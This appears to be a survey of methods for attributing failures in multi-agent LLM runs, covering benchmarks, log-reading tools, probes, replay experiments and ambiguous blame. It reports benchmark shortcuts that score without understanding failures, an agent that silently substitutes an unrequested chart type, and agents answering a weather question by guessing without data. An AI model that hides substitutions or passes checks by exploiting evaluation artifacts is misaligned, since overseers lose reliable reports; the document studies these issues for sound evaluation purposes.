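| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 61.9% / 46.0% | 78.6% / 39.3% |
| Direct prompt | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |

The percentages in the last two rows correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 63 and 28, so these rows seem to cover only half of the benchmark. The highest step accuracy on long runs, 39.3%, would then be 11 runs out of 28. Without any special method, Opus 5 scores 22.4% in one study and 35.7% in the other, so the choice of runs and the wording of the prompt can evidently matter as much as the differences between methods.

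Much of the progress since 2025 appears to come from better models. Opus 5 found 46.4% of the faulty steps in the short runs by reading the log once, and the graph method added nine percentage points. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Who&When records only the models' outputs, so a tool that could also read their inputs might do better.

### Adaptive Influence Graphs

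Engineers rarely read a long log from beginning to end. They open a tracing tool, find a suspicious span and follow its connections. Bakish and colleagues gave the diagnosing model a similar way to work, in three stages:

1. An agent called the builder inspects the log and draws a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and states what the agent received, did and produced. An arrow joins two nodes if the later one reused something from the earlier one that is connected to the failure. Its label says what the later node reused and how that went wrong.
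2. A critic checks the graph. Ordinary code tests its structure, for example that the arrows never form a loop, and a model compares the nodes with the log. A second model corrects any problems. This repeats up to three times.
3. A reader agent starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It may move the blame to an earlier node only if the original log confirms the error described on the arrow. When no arrow explains the error any more, it names the agent and the exact step.

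In the refund case, an arrow from the rate lookup to the calculation could show that the planner reused "20%" and therefore computed too high a refund. The reader could then trace the payment back to the calculation and then to the lookup. But the builder draws arrows only for material connected to the failure, so it needs some information about what went wrong before it starts. If nothing in the log gives the correct rate, the builder has no basis for flagging the 20%.

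Bakish and colleagues also tested simpler versions on the short runs, with Opus 5 throughout:

| What the model received | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| The plain log | 46.4% |
| The log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together | 48.8% |
| A graph with these groups as its nodes, in one prompt | 52.0% |
| The adaptive graph, in one prompt | 50.4% |
| The adaptive graph, with tools to explore it and the log | 55.2% |

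In 125 runs, the model found 11 more faulty steps with the full system than with the plain log, and four more than with the simpler graph. The difference of four could easily be chance. The adaptive graph helped only when the model could explore it.

Layout made a much bigger difference for two older models. Grouping each agent's consecutive steps, without changing the text, raised step accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A team with a cheap model should try this grouping before building a graph.

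Bakish and colleagues also report that their system came within three steps of the labelled mistake in 84% of the short runs. Three steps is a wide margin in a short run. In a run of nine steps, a system that always named the fourth step would be within three steps of any mistake in the first seven.

### Longer runs: LongRCA and CoLFA

Many real agent runs are much longer than those in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from five sets of tasks, including software repair, web browsing and travel planning (60% of the runs). The runs average 156 steps, and half of the labelled mistakes occurred 48 or more steps before the end.

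In one run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. A later check seemed to fix the budget, but it corrected only a different mistake, in the food and activities budget, and left the hotel total wrong. The benchmark's correct answer is the earliest decisive mistake that no later step repaired, which here is the recording of the hotel price.

Twenty-two computer science students labelled the runs. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same agent in 66.1% of cases and the same step in 40.3%. Their steps were more than 20 apart in 38.1% of cases. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the researchers removed 60 runs that remained ambiguous or had poor labels. A tool with 24% step accuracy still does badly on this benchmark, but a person working alone would not get close to 100% either.

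CoLFA reduces how much the model has to read. Simple rules select the steps, and the model is called only once:

1. The program links steps where one agent hands work to another, or where a distinctive number, identifier or quotation reappears. It ignores details that already appear in the task or in more than about a quarter of the records.
2. It works backwards from the final result. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the result, then looks for related steps by the agent that supplied the material. It also keeps steps by other agents that link directly to these.
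3. It writes out the selected steps, with pointers in place of repeated passages, and adds a short overview of the whole run.
4. The model reads this and names one of the selected steps.

If the refund were part of a run of 150 steps, the program could use the figure €80 to link the payment to the planner's calculation, and "20%" to link the calculation to the policy agent's answer. But if an agent rounded or paraphrased a figure, the program could miss the link and leave out the faulty step, and the model then couldn't identify it.

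The table compares results on all 1,140 runs. RCTA is Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method. It retrieves suspicious steps along with the instructions the agent had received, so that the model can judge whether the mistake began in those instructions. None of the methods received the correct answer.

| Method | Model | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 42.0% | 1.4% | 10.8% |
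| Step by step | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| CoLFA | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| RCTA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |

Luo and colleagues report that CoLFA had the highest step accuracy of the methods they compared, but they didn't include RCTA. The two methods appear about equally accurate, though they were tested with different models. CoLFA's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer tokens, about 22,000 per run compared with 53,000 for reading the whole trace at once and 950,000 for reading it step by step.

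The agent accuracies look less impressive compared with a simple rule. Always naming the agent role most often at fault in each set of tasks gives 40.3% accuracy, only about 11 points below RCTA.

Another test by Luo and colleagues suggests that selecting steps contributes less than it appears to in the table. DeepSeek reached 17.9% when given CoLFA's prompt and the full text of every step, while the all-at-once method reached 1.4% with almost the same number of tokens. So most of the improvement seems to come from how the question is phrased in the prompt, and CoLFA's selection and layout add the last four points. Comparisons between a new method and all-at-once reading should use equally good prompts for both.

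### Do models know more than they say?

Zheng, Wu and colleagues investigated why direct prompts work badly. They studied seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on the runs in Who&When. For each model, they trained a linear probe on labelled runs and tested it on others. The probe is a simple classifier that scores each step using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading.

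On the short runs, the probes found 37% to 48% of the faulty steps, while the best prompt for each model found 11% to 24%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning the model has the information internally but doesn't use it in its answer.

They then tried to close the gap with a technique called grafting. It identifies attention heads (parts of the model that select which earlier text to use) that tend to focus on the faulty step. The software picks a step by taking a vote among these heads, then strengthens that step's number in the heads that produce the answer. For the smallest Qwen model, step accuracy on short runs rose from 23.8% to 38.1%. The method needs labelled runs to choose the heads and access to the model's internals.

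The probes are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than they first appear. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li et al., 2026) trained a ranking program on word and character patterns, without a language model, and the program found 37.5% of the faulty steps in the same set of short runs. A probe with a similar score may therefore have learned which wording tends to accompany a labelled mistake. The best probe scored ten points higher than the ranking program, so the activations probably contain more than these wording patterns.

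The gap also may not exist in larger models. With a direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the faulty steps in the short runs and Opus 5 found 50.8%, both more than any of the probes. Zheng, Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy doesn't grow consistently with model size. This is true among their small models, but all five large models they tested did far better than any small one. Their study helps explain why small models fail when asked directly, but the errors large models still make need another explanation.

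### High scores without reading the run

A method can score well on a benchmark without understanding the failures in it. Two audits found rules that score well using almost no information.

#### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif had agents handle customer requests to an airline and an online shop in τ-bench, a public test that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up or passed the customer to a human while the goal was still reachable, so no earlier action had ruined the run. In these cases the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the faulty step, which is nearly always at the end.

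Always naming the last step as the faulty one was correct in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases in three groups of runs. In the 88% group, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one action, so the last step was the only possible answer. GPT-4o did worse than this rule because it tended to name an earlier cause. Mistral-Small-24B improved from 41% to 85% in the 88% group when the researchers explained how they had labelled omissions, so its low score was mostly due to a different definition of the faulty step.

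This is a strong criticism of benchmarks with many omissions, but Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that their labels put the faulty step at the end by design. The rule dropped to near chance on failures where they could confirm that one action had made success impossible. The proportion of such failures varies with the agent and the task. It was 2% for a small Llama model on the shop's requests and 87% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks.

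The criticism barely applies to the recent results on Who&When. Always naming the first step is correct in 15.9% of short runs, and always naming the last step is correct in 12.1% of long ones, but the best 2026 methods score far higher. The original 2025 results are more doubtful. On long runs, the best method that wasn't given the task's correct answer scored 8.8%, which is lower than always naming the last step.

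#### The last step with reasoning

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks that contain deliberate mistakes. One is Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. Each mistake comes from an instruction added to the agent's prompt at one step, after which the run continues. The faulty step is therefore known without paying experts to label it.

In the ALFAgent part of the benchmark, an agent searches for objects in a text-based game. The records contain the agent's reasoning up to and including the inserted mistake, but none afterwards, so the last step with any reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs (99.7%). GPT-4.1 read the runs and identified the faulty step in 58.8% of them.

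Xu and Gao then checked whether models use this clue. They filled the empty reasoning fields after the mistake with plausible text about the task, so that the reasoning continued to step 30. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. None of the 361 correct answers these models had given at the old boundary moved to step 30. But the accuracy of models that the researchers had trained on the benchmark's labels, which had been nearly 100%, fell by 31 to 99 points. The clue is a serious problem for trained models but a small one for models that receive only a prompt.

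ALFAgent is the only one of the benchmark's eight text systems in which the reasoning stops at the mistake. A second clue, in the wording of the reasoning, is more widespread. A simple word classifier that reads each step's reasoning on its own found every mistake in ALFAgent and 95% of those in another system with 3,276 runs. The classifier can't compare a statement with an earlier step, so it can't detect, for example, that an agent falsely claimed to have found a book. Xu and Gao could not determine whether the inserted text states the mistake plainly or contains some other trace of the insertion.

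Natural failures are much harder for such programs than inserted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a word classifier found 65.7% of inserted mistakes and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two tied overall at 50.3% only because of the benchmark's mix of inserted and natural failures. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in AFTraj is inserted. Duan and colleagues saw the same pattern with their ranking program, which found 90.9% of the inserted mistakes in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

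Who&When and LongRCA contain only natural failures, so this second audit does not undermine their results. But it gives buyers a reason to ask whether a vendor measured its accuracy on inserted mistakes.

The choice of score can also mislead. In Aegis, a third benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

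### What an investigator can expect

Suppose an engineer needs one minute to read each step of a run with 156 steps. A tool as accurate as RCTA names a step within five steps of the labelled mistake in 37% of cases. If the engineer first reads the 11 steps around the tool's answer, and reads the rest only when the mistake isn't there, the average time falls from 156 minutes to about 102. This saving assumes the engineer recognises the mistake on reading it, which the disagreements among LongRCA's annotators suggest is optimistic.

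When a model seems to have named the wrong step, the engineer should usually check earlier ones. In ALFAgent, 87 of GPT-4.1's 128 wrong answers were steps that came after the real mistake, typically by about eight steps, and Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 made the same kind of error in the AgentTrace test.

A ranked list of likely faulty steps is more useful than one answer. The top three steps on Duan and colleagues' list included the labelled mistake in 78% of Who&When's short runs, compared with 52% for listing the first three steps of each run. A list of three probably won't work as well for a run of 156 steps.

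A single diagnosis is too unreliable to settle a dispute between companies. On LongRCA, the best tools name the wrong agent in almost half the runs, so the shop could not reasonably charge its payment provider for a failure just because a model blamed the payment agent. Totals over many runs are more useful. In Who&When's long runs, all three original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, although they were wrong about many individual runs. A team could use such totals to decide which agent to improve first. It should still check some of the runs by hand, because a tool that tends to blame later steps will also overcount the failures caused by agents that act late in a run.

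These accuracies also apply only to runs already known to have failed. Finding the failed runs automatically adds further errors. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that catches 63% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of good runs. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 refunds are wrong, it would flag 63 of them along with 990 correct ones. An attribution tool that must always name a faulty step would then wrongly blame a step in each of the 990.

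Before relying on a tool, a team can label about 50 of its own failures and compare the tool's answers with those from three simple rules: always naming the first step, the last step, or the agent most often at fault. With 50 runs, a measured accuracy of 50% could be off by about 14 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to reject a tool that barely beats the rules, but usually not enough to choose between two good tools.

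## Can replaying a run show which step caused the failure?

A tool that reads a log can only suggest which step caused a failure, because the log doesn't show whether a step caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. An engineer can test the suggestion by restoring the run to the moment before that step, changing the step, and seeing whether the agents now succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about what in an agent's history made it fail should rest on such tests.

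Replay can show that changing one step would probably have prevented the failure, but not that the fault began there. Its results are reliable only to the extent that the restored run matches the original.

### How replay works

A replay has five stages:

1. Record: during the original run, software saves every request to a model or tool, together with the result.
2. Restore: the engineer restarts the system and feeds it the saved results up to the chosen step, so the agents can't take a different path on the way.
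3. Change: the engineer replaces one action.
4. Continue: the agents carry on by themselves. The engineer repeats this several times, because the agents may act differently each time.
5. Control: the engineer restores the same point again, repeats the original action, and lets the agents continue the same number of times.

Suppose the engineer suspects step 2 of the refund, where the policy agent reported 20%. The replay changes that answer to 10%. These results are invented:

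| Policy agent's answer | Runs that pay the correct €40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correction) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 20% (control) | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The correction raised the success rate from 20% to 80%, an effect of 60 percentage points. In the one successful control run, the planner might have opened the current policy page and noticed the conflict. Without control runs, the engineer would also credit the correction for recoveries like that one. The one failure after the correction doesn't disprove the diagnosis.

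Five runs on each side are too few to rule out chance. If the correction made no difference and five of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly about one time in five. With 20 runs on each side and the same success rates, that would happen less than one time in 2,000.

### Replay compared with starting again

A simpler approach is to run the whole task again. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, compared this with SymTrace, their replay system. SymTrace saves each run as a replay bundle with six parts:

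| Part of the bundle | In the refund |
|---|---|
| Task | The customer's request |
| Initial state | The order and the memory store, including note N-77 |
| Configuration | Models, prompts and settings |
| Dependency graph | The payment depends on the calculation, which depends on the rate |
| Order of events | Lookup, calculation, check, payment |
| Model and tool records | Each request with its result, such as "20%" |

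The bundle stores the order of events separately because a dependency graph doesn't fix it when two agents work at the same time.

To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the original system and intercepts its calls. Before a chosen step, it compares each request with the recorded one, returning the recorded result if they match and stopping the replay if they don't. From that step onward, it sends calls to live models and tools.

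Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI, a framework that gives each agent a role. Human annotators marked a failing step in each run. The researchers then measured how often the same failure came back when nobody tried to repair it. It came back in 67.97% of full reruns and 80.78% of replays from the marked step. It came back in all three attempts for 41.42% of cases with full reruns and 52.43% with replays.

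Full reruns rarely succeed on these tasks, so most reruns that didn't reproduce the original failure must have failed in some other way. An engineer who sees the task fail again may therefore be looking at a different fault.

Replay's advantage was modest partly because SymTrace often had few recorded steps to restore. In 71% of cases it reused only two or three, and in those cases replay reproduced the failure 9.8 percentage points more often than a rerun. When it reused nine or more, the difference was 25.7 points. Changes in how external services responded also interfered with replay. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it during the replay with a "too many requests" error.

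#### Repair rates

Luan and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. They allowed up to three attempts for full reruns and one for the methods that changed a single step.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Restart from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
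| Rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Targeted change at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

For the targeted change, SymTrace used fixed rules and a language model to look for visible symptoms, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error. It then restored the run to the point where the symptom appeared and added an instruction to address it. This repaired 108 of the 536 failures, compared with 37 for unguided reruns.

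Restarting from random steps gave poor results, so a second attempt from an arbitrary point in the run is not enough. But only the restarts from the suspicious step included an instruction, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much came from the instruction. A control that restarted from the suspicious step without the instruction would have separated the two effects.

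A successful rerun is weak evidence that the fault was repaired. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times with the same settings, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. In one case, agents had to work out how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. In one unguided rerun, the agents still lacked the data and answered 30% based on general weather patterns, and the evaluator accepted the answer.

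### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to compare models that diagnose failures. Its benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent handles late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, so the software can restore any step. Before it changes anything, it checks that every earlier tool result matches the record byte for byte.

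In the after-the-fact test, a model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues the run five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates, as in the refund example. The software deletes or shortens free-text explanations so that the model can't use them to pass advice to the agent.

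Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures averaging 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the largest effect, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the smallest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so these scores don't reliably rank the models. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which raised Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points when used. Every model failed to repair the same five failures.

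As a control, the software repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this control, diagnoses that changed nothing would have received credit.

Always naming the last step scored up to 96% on Naagarajan and Streif's labels but did poorly in this test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose the step and +28.1 when it had to act at the last one. When models picked the last step themselves, though, 90% of the continuations succeeded, typically because the agent had left out one final action.

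The benchmark includes a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and recovered in at most 20% of control runs from an early point. This makes the effect of a correction easier to measure but excludes one-off failures, which may be common among better agents. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced three repeated failures, and the agent recovered from them in 60% to 80% of control runs. Such a high recovery rate leaves little room for a correction to improve the result, so an engineer may have to conclude that the agent failed by chance.

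### A repair can work where the fault did not begin

In one ReplayRCA run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent a missing or incomplete email about it. The diagnosing models proposed different repairs:

| Step changed | Replacement action | Success after change | Success of control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
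| 34 | Look up one of the customer's orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

(The first row gives the result for seven of the models. Two others also changed the email, and four of their five continuations succeeded.)

Repairs at steps 34 and 43 both worked, so the replay can't single out one of them as the cause. Canale and Soulis make the same point with an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and making it pay the right amount are both good repairs, but only the first fixes the original mistake. The last row shows that a plausible correction can do harm. The recorded run had no refund error, so the "corrected" amount was presumably wrong.

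Changing a step can fix the outcome even if that step contained no mistake. In the refund case, the planner's question to the policy agent was reasonable, but if the engineer replaced it with "read the current policy page", the shop would probably pay €40. The replay would show a large effect at step 1 only because new information is useful there. No replay of the November run can change the September run that wrote note N-77. Deciding which step to blame still requires knowing what each agent was supposed to do.

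To get closer to the origin, the engineer can alter the suspected cause instead of supplying the right answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four changes to the history that an agent sees:

- Repair an error in the history.
- Keep a passage word for word but change who appears to have written it.
- Replace a passage with neutral text of the same length.
- Insert an error into a history that didn't have it.

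The engineer could swap note N-77 for an irrelevant note of equal length, then insert N-77 into a run that normally pays the right amount. If the overpayments stop in the first test and start in the second, that is better evidence that the note caused them than a corrected answer at step 2. Changing the apparent author can also affect the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own earlier reasoning.

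The edited history also has to match the state of the world. If the engineer changes "€80 paid" to "€40 paid" after €80 has left the account, the agent may notice that the balance doesn't match the history and react to the contradiction. Starting the replay before the payment avoids this.

Many failed runs have no single step that made the goal unreachable. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs by applying the correct actions to a copy of the database at every point in each run. One of the agent's actions had made the goal unreachable in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others, an engineer can use replay to look for a step where guidance would have helped the agent, but many steps may qualify.

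### Why a restored run can differ from the original

#### Variation in the model's output

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the token it rates most likely, so the same input should give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why it often doesn't. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

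The lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In an agent, a difference that small could change a search query and every step after it.

According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these rounding differences have a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the number of processors and the precision of the arithmetic also affect the output.

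Engineers can remove the batch effect by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of the lab's answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. On a shared server, the slowdown can affect every request. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repeatability cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

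This option is realistic for a company that runs an open model on its own machines. Customers of a hosted model usually have to accept the settings the provider offers. For example, AWS's developer page *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, so temperature zero isn't available. In practice, these customers can compensate by running more continuations and an equal number of controls.

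#### State that the snapshot leaves out

Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that restoring a run may require a snapshot of the environment and the random seeds, though even a snapshot can leave out something important.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested replay in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and let a fixed program, rather than a language model, continue the run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots did not save the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

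An engineer who only compared restored copies with each other would not have noticed the missing state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want studies to report how often an unedited replay agrees with the original run. But the final grade was the same in all their conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing state would have changed a diagnosis.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 old failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the agents' recorded code without a model. A case passed their strict check if two replays both reproduced the printed outputs, the database changes and the test verdict. With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 passed. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed.

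Most of this 26-case gap came from differences in the printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and verdicts, the gap shrank to four cases, with one more unresolved. Those four had real differences in their data, including text messages. Ignoring the printed text is reasonable for recorded code, which runs the same way regardless, but a live agent might read the different text and change its plan.

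Passing the strict check didn't guarantee that restored runs would behave the same way afterward either. In one case that passed under both settings, the two restored databases were identical. Liu and Lu then sent each restored run the same request for a password-reset code. Both gave the same response, but they stored different data because their random-number generators were at different positions. In a second test on the same case, one restored run accepted a login token and the other rejected it.

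How closely a replay must match the original run depends on what the engineer wants to test. For the refund, matching the rate, calculation and payment may be enough. If a later agent logs in or issues a code, the hidden state matters too.

#### Hidden reasoning

Some of the missing state belongs to the model's provider. Claude's reasoning reaches developers in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check meant to stop people from copying the model's abilities. If anyone has edited the text before a piece of reasoning, the service returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop that reasoning. This makes replays that change earlier text harder. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on several other models.

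An engineer who changes only the latest action can keep the earlier reasoning, because nothing before that reasoning has changed. Removing an old note from the middle of a long history triggers the check, because the note came before later reasoning. If the engineer drops that reasoning from the test runs, dropping it from the control runs too keeps the comparison fair, but both sets of runs then differ from the original.

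Outside investigators have a further difficulty because, on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and two other models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. The service drops the reasoning for any other account and continues without returning an error.

#### A changed world

Replaying a run can be difficult because websites and prices change and services limit how often a program can call them. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that replayed clicks can also get out of sync with the saved run when a button appears later than it did the first time. The researchers retried such replays up to three times and excluded the cases that still failed. Excluding cases is reasonable in an experiment, but an investigator may have only one.

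The model may have changed since the failed run. Canale and Soulis note that an engineer can keep a fixed copy of an open model, but hosted models change over time. If the provider has retired the model, the engineer can only test a different one, whose success or failure is weak evidence of what the original would have done.

The most serious problem with replaying a run is that it can repeat actions that are hard to undo. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, a developer can restart a run from a saved point, with or without changes. LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that everything after that point runs again, including requests to outside services. Ten live replays of the refund could therefore send the customer ten more payments. The payment service might not recognise them as repeats, because restored agents can word their requests slightly differently, a danger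 that *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes.

The engineer therefore has to disconnect the real payment agent. Returning its recorded answer won't work after a correction, since "€80 paid" is the wrong reply to a request for €40. The shop needs a simulated payment service that responds to whatever the agents ask. UK AISI took this approach when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack with generated tool responses. But the result depends partly on how closely the simulation matches the real service.

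### Choosing which steps to replay

Testing every step takes a lot of computation. For a run of 156 steps, five corrections and five controls at each step require 1,560 continuations, and each may involve dozens of model calls.

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) trains a small program to predict which events are worth replaying. The program uses 13 features, such as an event's place in the graph and whether it involves memory. On types of traces it had not been trained on, its five choices covered 93% of the events that replay would have ranked highest, compared with about 45% for random choices.

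The program learned from replays that removed or altered events, so it predicts which events influenced the outcome. An influential event may be correct, like the planner's multiplication in the refund. Most of the traces came from question-answering, summarising and programming datasets, so its accuracy may be lower on long runs from real products.

An engineer can reduce the number of continuations to 30 by replaying only the three steps that a log-reading tool ranks as most likely to have caused the failure. If none of the three shows an effect, the engineer can replay earlier steps.

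## When can a failure not be pinned on one component or company?

An engineer can replay every suspicious step of a run and still have two explanations that fit the results. This tends to happen where two parts of the system interact, such as a model and its harness, an instruction and the agent that follows it, or one company's agent and another's. Better records settle some of these cases, but in others people with identical records would still disagree, as the experts who labelled MP-Bench did.

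### The model or the harness

Siddharth and colleagues found two faults in their IBM system that lay between a model and the software around it. The first affected an agent that manages stored traces using Meta's Llama 3.3. The model handled tool results normally behind one gateway, but on IBM's watsonx platform it kept repeating one tool call until the harness stopped it. The cause was the chat template on watsonx, which arranges separate messages into the single text that the model reads. The template ignored tool results whenever the harness had also sent a system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The team fixed the problem by moving those instructions, word for word, into the first user message.

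An engineer who had recorded every request would probably have blamed the model, because the requests contained the tool results. The gap would show up only in the template's output, which customers of a hosted model can rarely see. Even if they could, the company that built the model and the company that ran it might each consider the template the other's responsibility.

In the second case, a charting agent's prompt told the model not to put a certain formatting marker around its output, but the program that read the output accepted only text with that marker. Both models the team tested followed the prompt, so the system as shipped would have produced no charts. Changing either the prompt or the program would have fixed this, so a replay can't show which one was wrong. Tests with made-up model output can't catch this kind of fault because they don't show how a real model responds to the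 prompt. Siddharth and colleagues recommend testing such programs on real model output, which would have exposed the mismatch but not shown whose mistake it was.

### Unclear instructions

The charting agent's prompt allowed only five types of chart. When users asked for another type, such as a histogram, the agent drew one of the five instead, and the model that graded the charts marked this as wrong. With Llama, 97.8% of charts for general requests passed the grader's check on chart type and logic, compared with 62.3% for specific requests. The restriction caused most of the failures on specific requests. One could blame the developer for forbidding histograms, or the agent for not telling the user about the substitution.

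An investigator needs the full instructions that each agent received, with their versions. Giving the same instructions to several other models also helps. If most of them make the same mistake, the problem is more likely to be the instructions, but if only one model makes it, the problem is more likely to be that model's judgement. Someone still has to decide how much a competent agent should work out for itself, and people will probably expect more as models improve.

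### A lasting defect or an unlucky sample

Suppose the policy agent reads a correct note and still reports the wrong rate. The engineer replays the step 20 times, and the agent gets it right every time. The agent could still have a recurring fault. If it misreads one correct note in 200, it has a 90% chance of passing all 20 replays, but it would get about 50 refunds wrong in 10,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 clean replays rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Ruling out a rate of one in 200 takes about 600 clean replays.

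Records of each failure's time, software version and server are useful because failures that cluster suggest a lasting fault. If the failures don't cluster, the engineer may learn how often the agent fails but not why it failed for this customer.

### Missing checks and inherited notes

A trace can't contain a span for a check that nobody built. Under the role-based rule, the policy agent is at fault for the wrong refund, but a reviewer might instead blame the developers for not having any agent confirm the rate. Design documents would show whether the developers had considered such a check. But some extra check could have prevented almost any failure, so a missing check is a fault only if a careful developer would have included it.

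The outdated note raises a similar problem. It was accurate when the policy agent wrote it on 2 September, and it became wrong when the sale ended, which was not a step in any run. A record of who wrote the note, when, and from which source would show that the writer left out the end date. But the reader could also have asked for the date, and the memory store could have required one. The shop can't determine from those records which of the three should have made sure the date was included.

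### When a different model answers

An agent's software requests a model by name, but other software may determine which model answers. A router picks a model for each request, often a cheaper one for requests that look easy. A fallback sends a request to a second model when the first is overloaded or a safety filter flags the request. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

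Whether a trace reveals a change depends on where it happens:

| What changes | Recorded name of the responding model | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider puts a new version behind a general name | Changes | Yes, if the software records this name |
| A router or fallback picks another model | Changes, if the router passes the name on | Sometimes |
| A hosting company runs another model under the requested name | Stays the same | No |
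| The right model runs on a faulty server | Stays the same | No |

OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, so the shop can't rely on it. The conventions also recommend recording `gen_ai.response.id`, a unique ID for each answer, which could help more. With that ID, the shop could ask the provider which model and server produced the answer, as long as the provider still has the logs and any router in between has kept the original ID. The customer would still have to trust what the provider reports.

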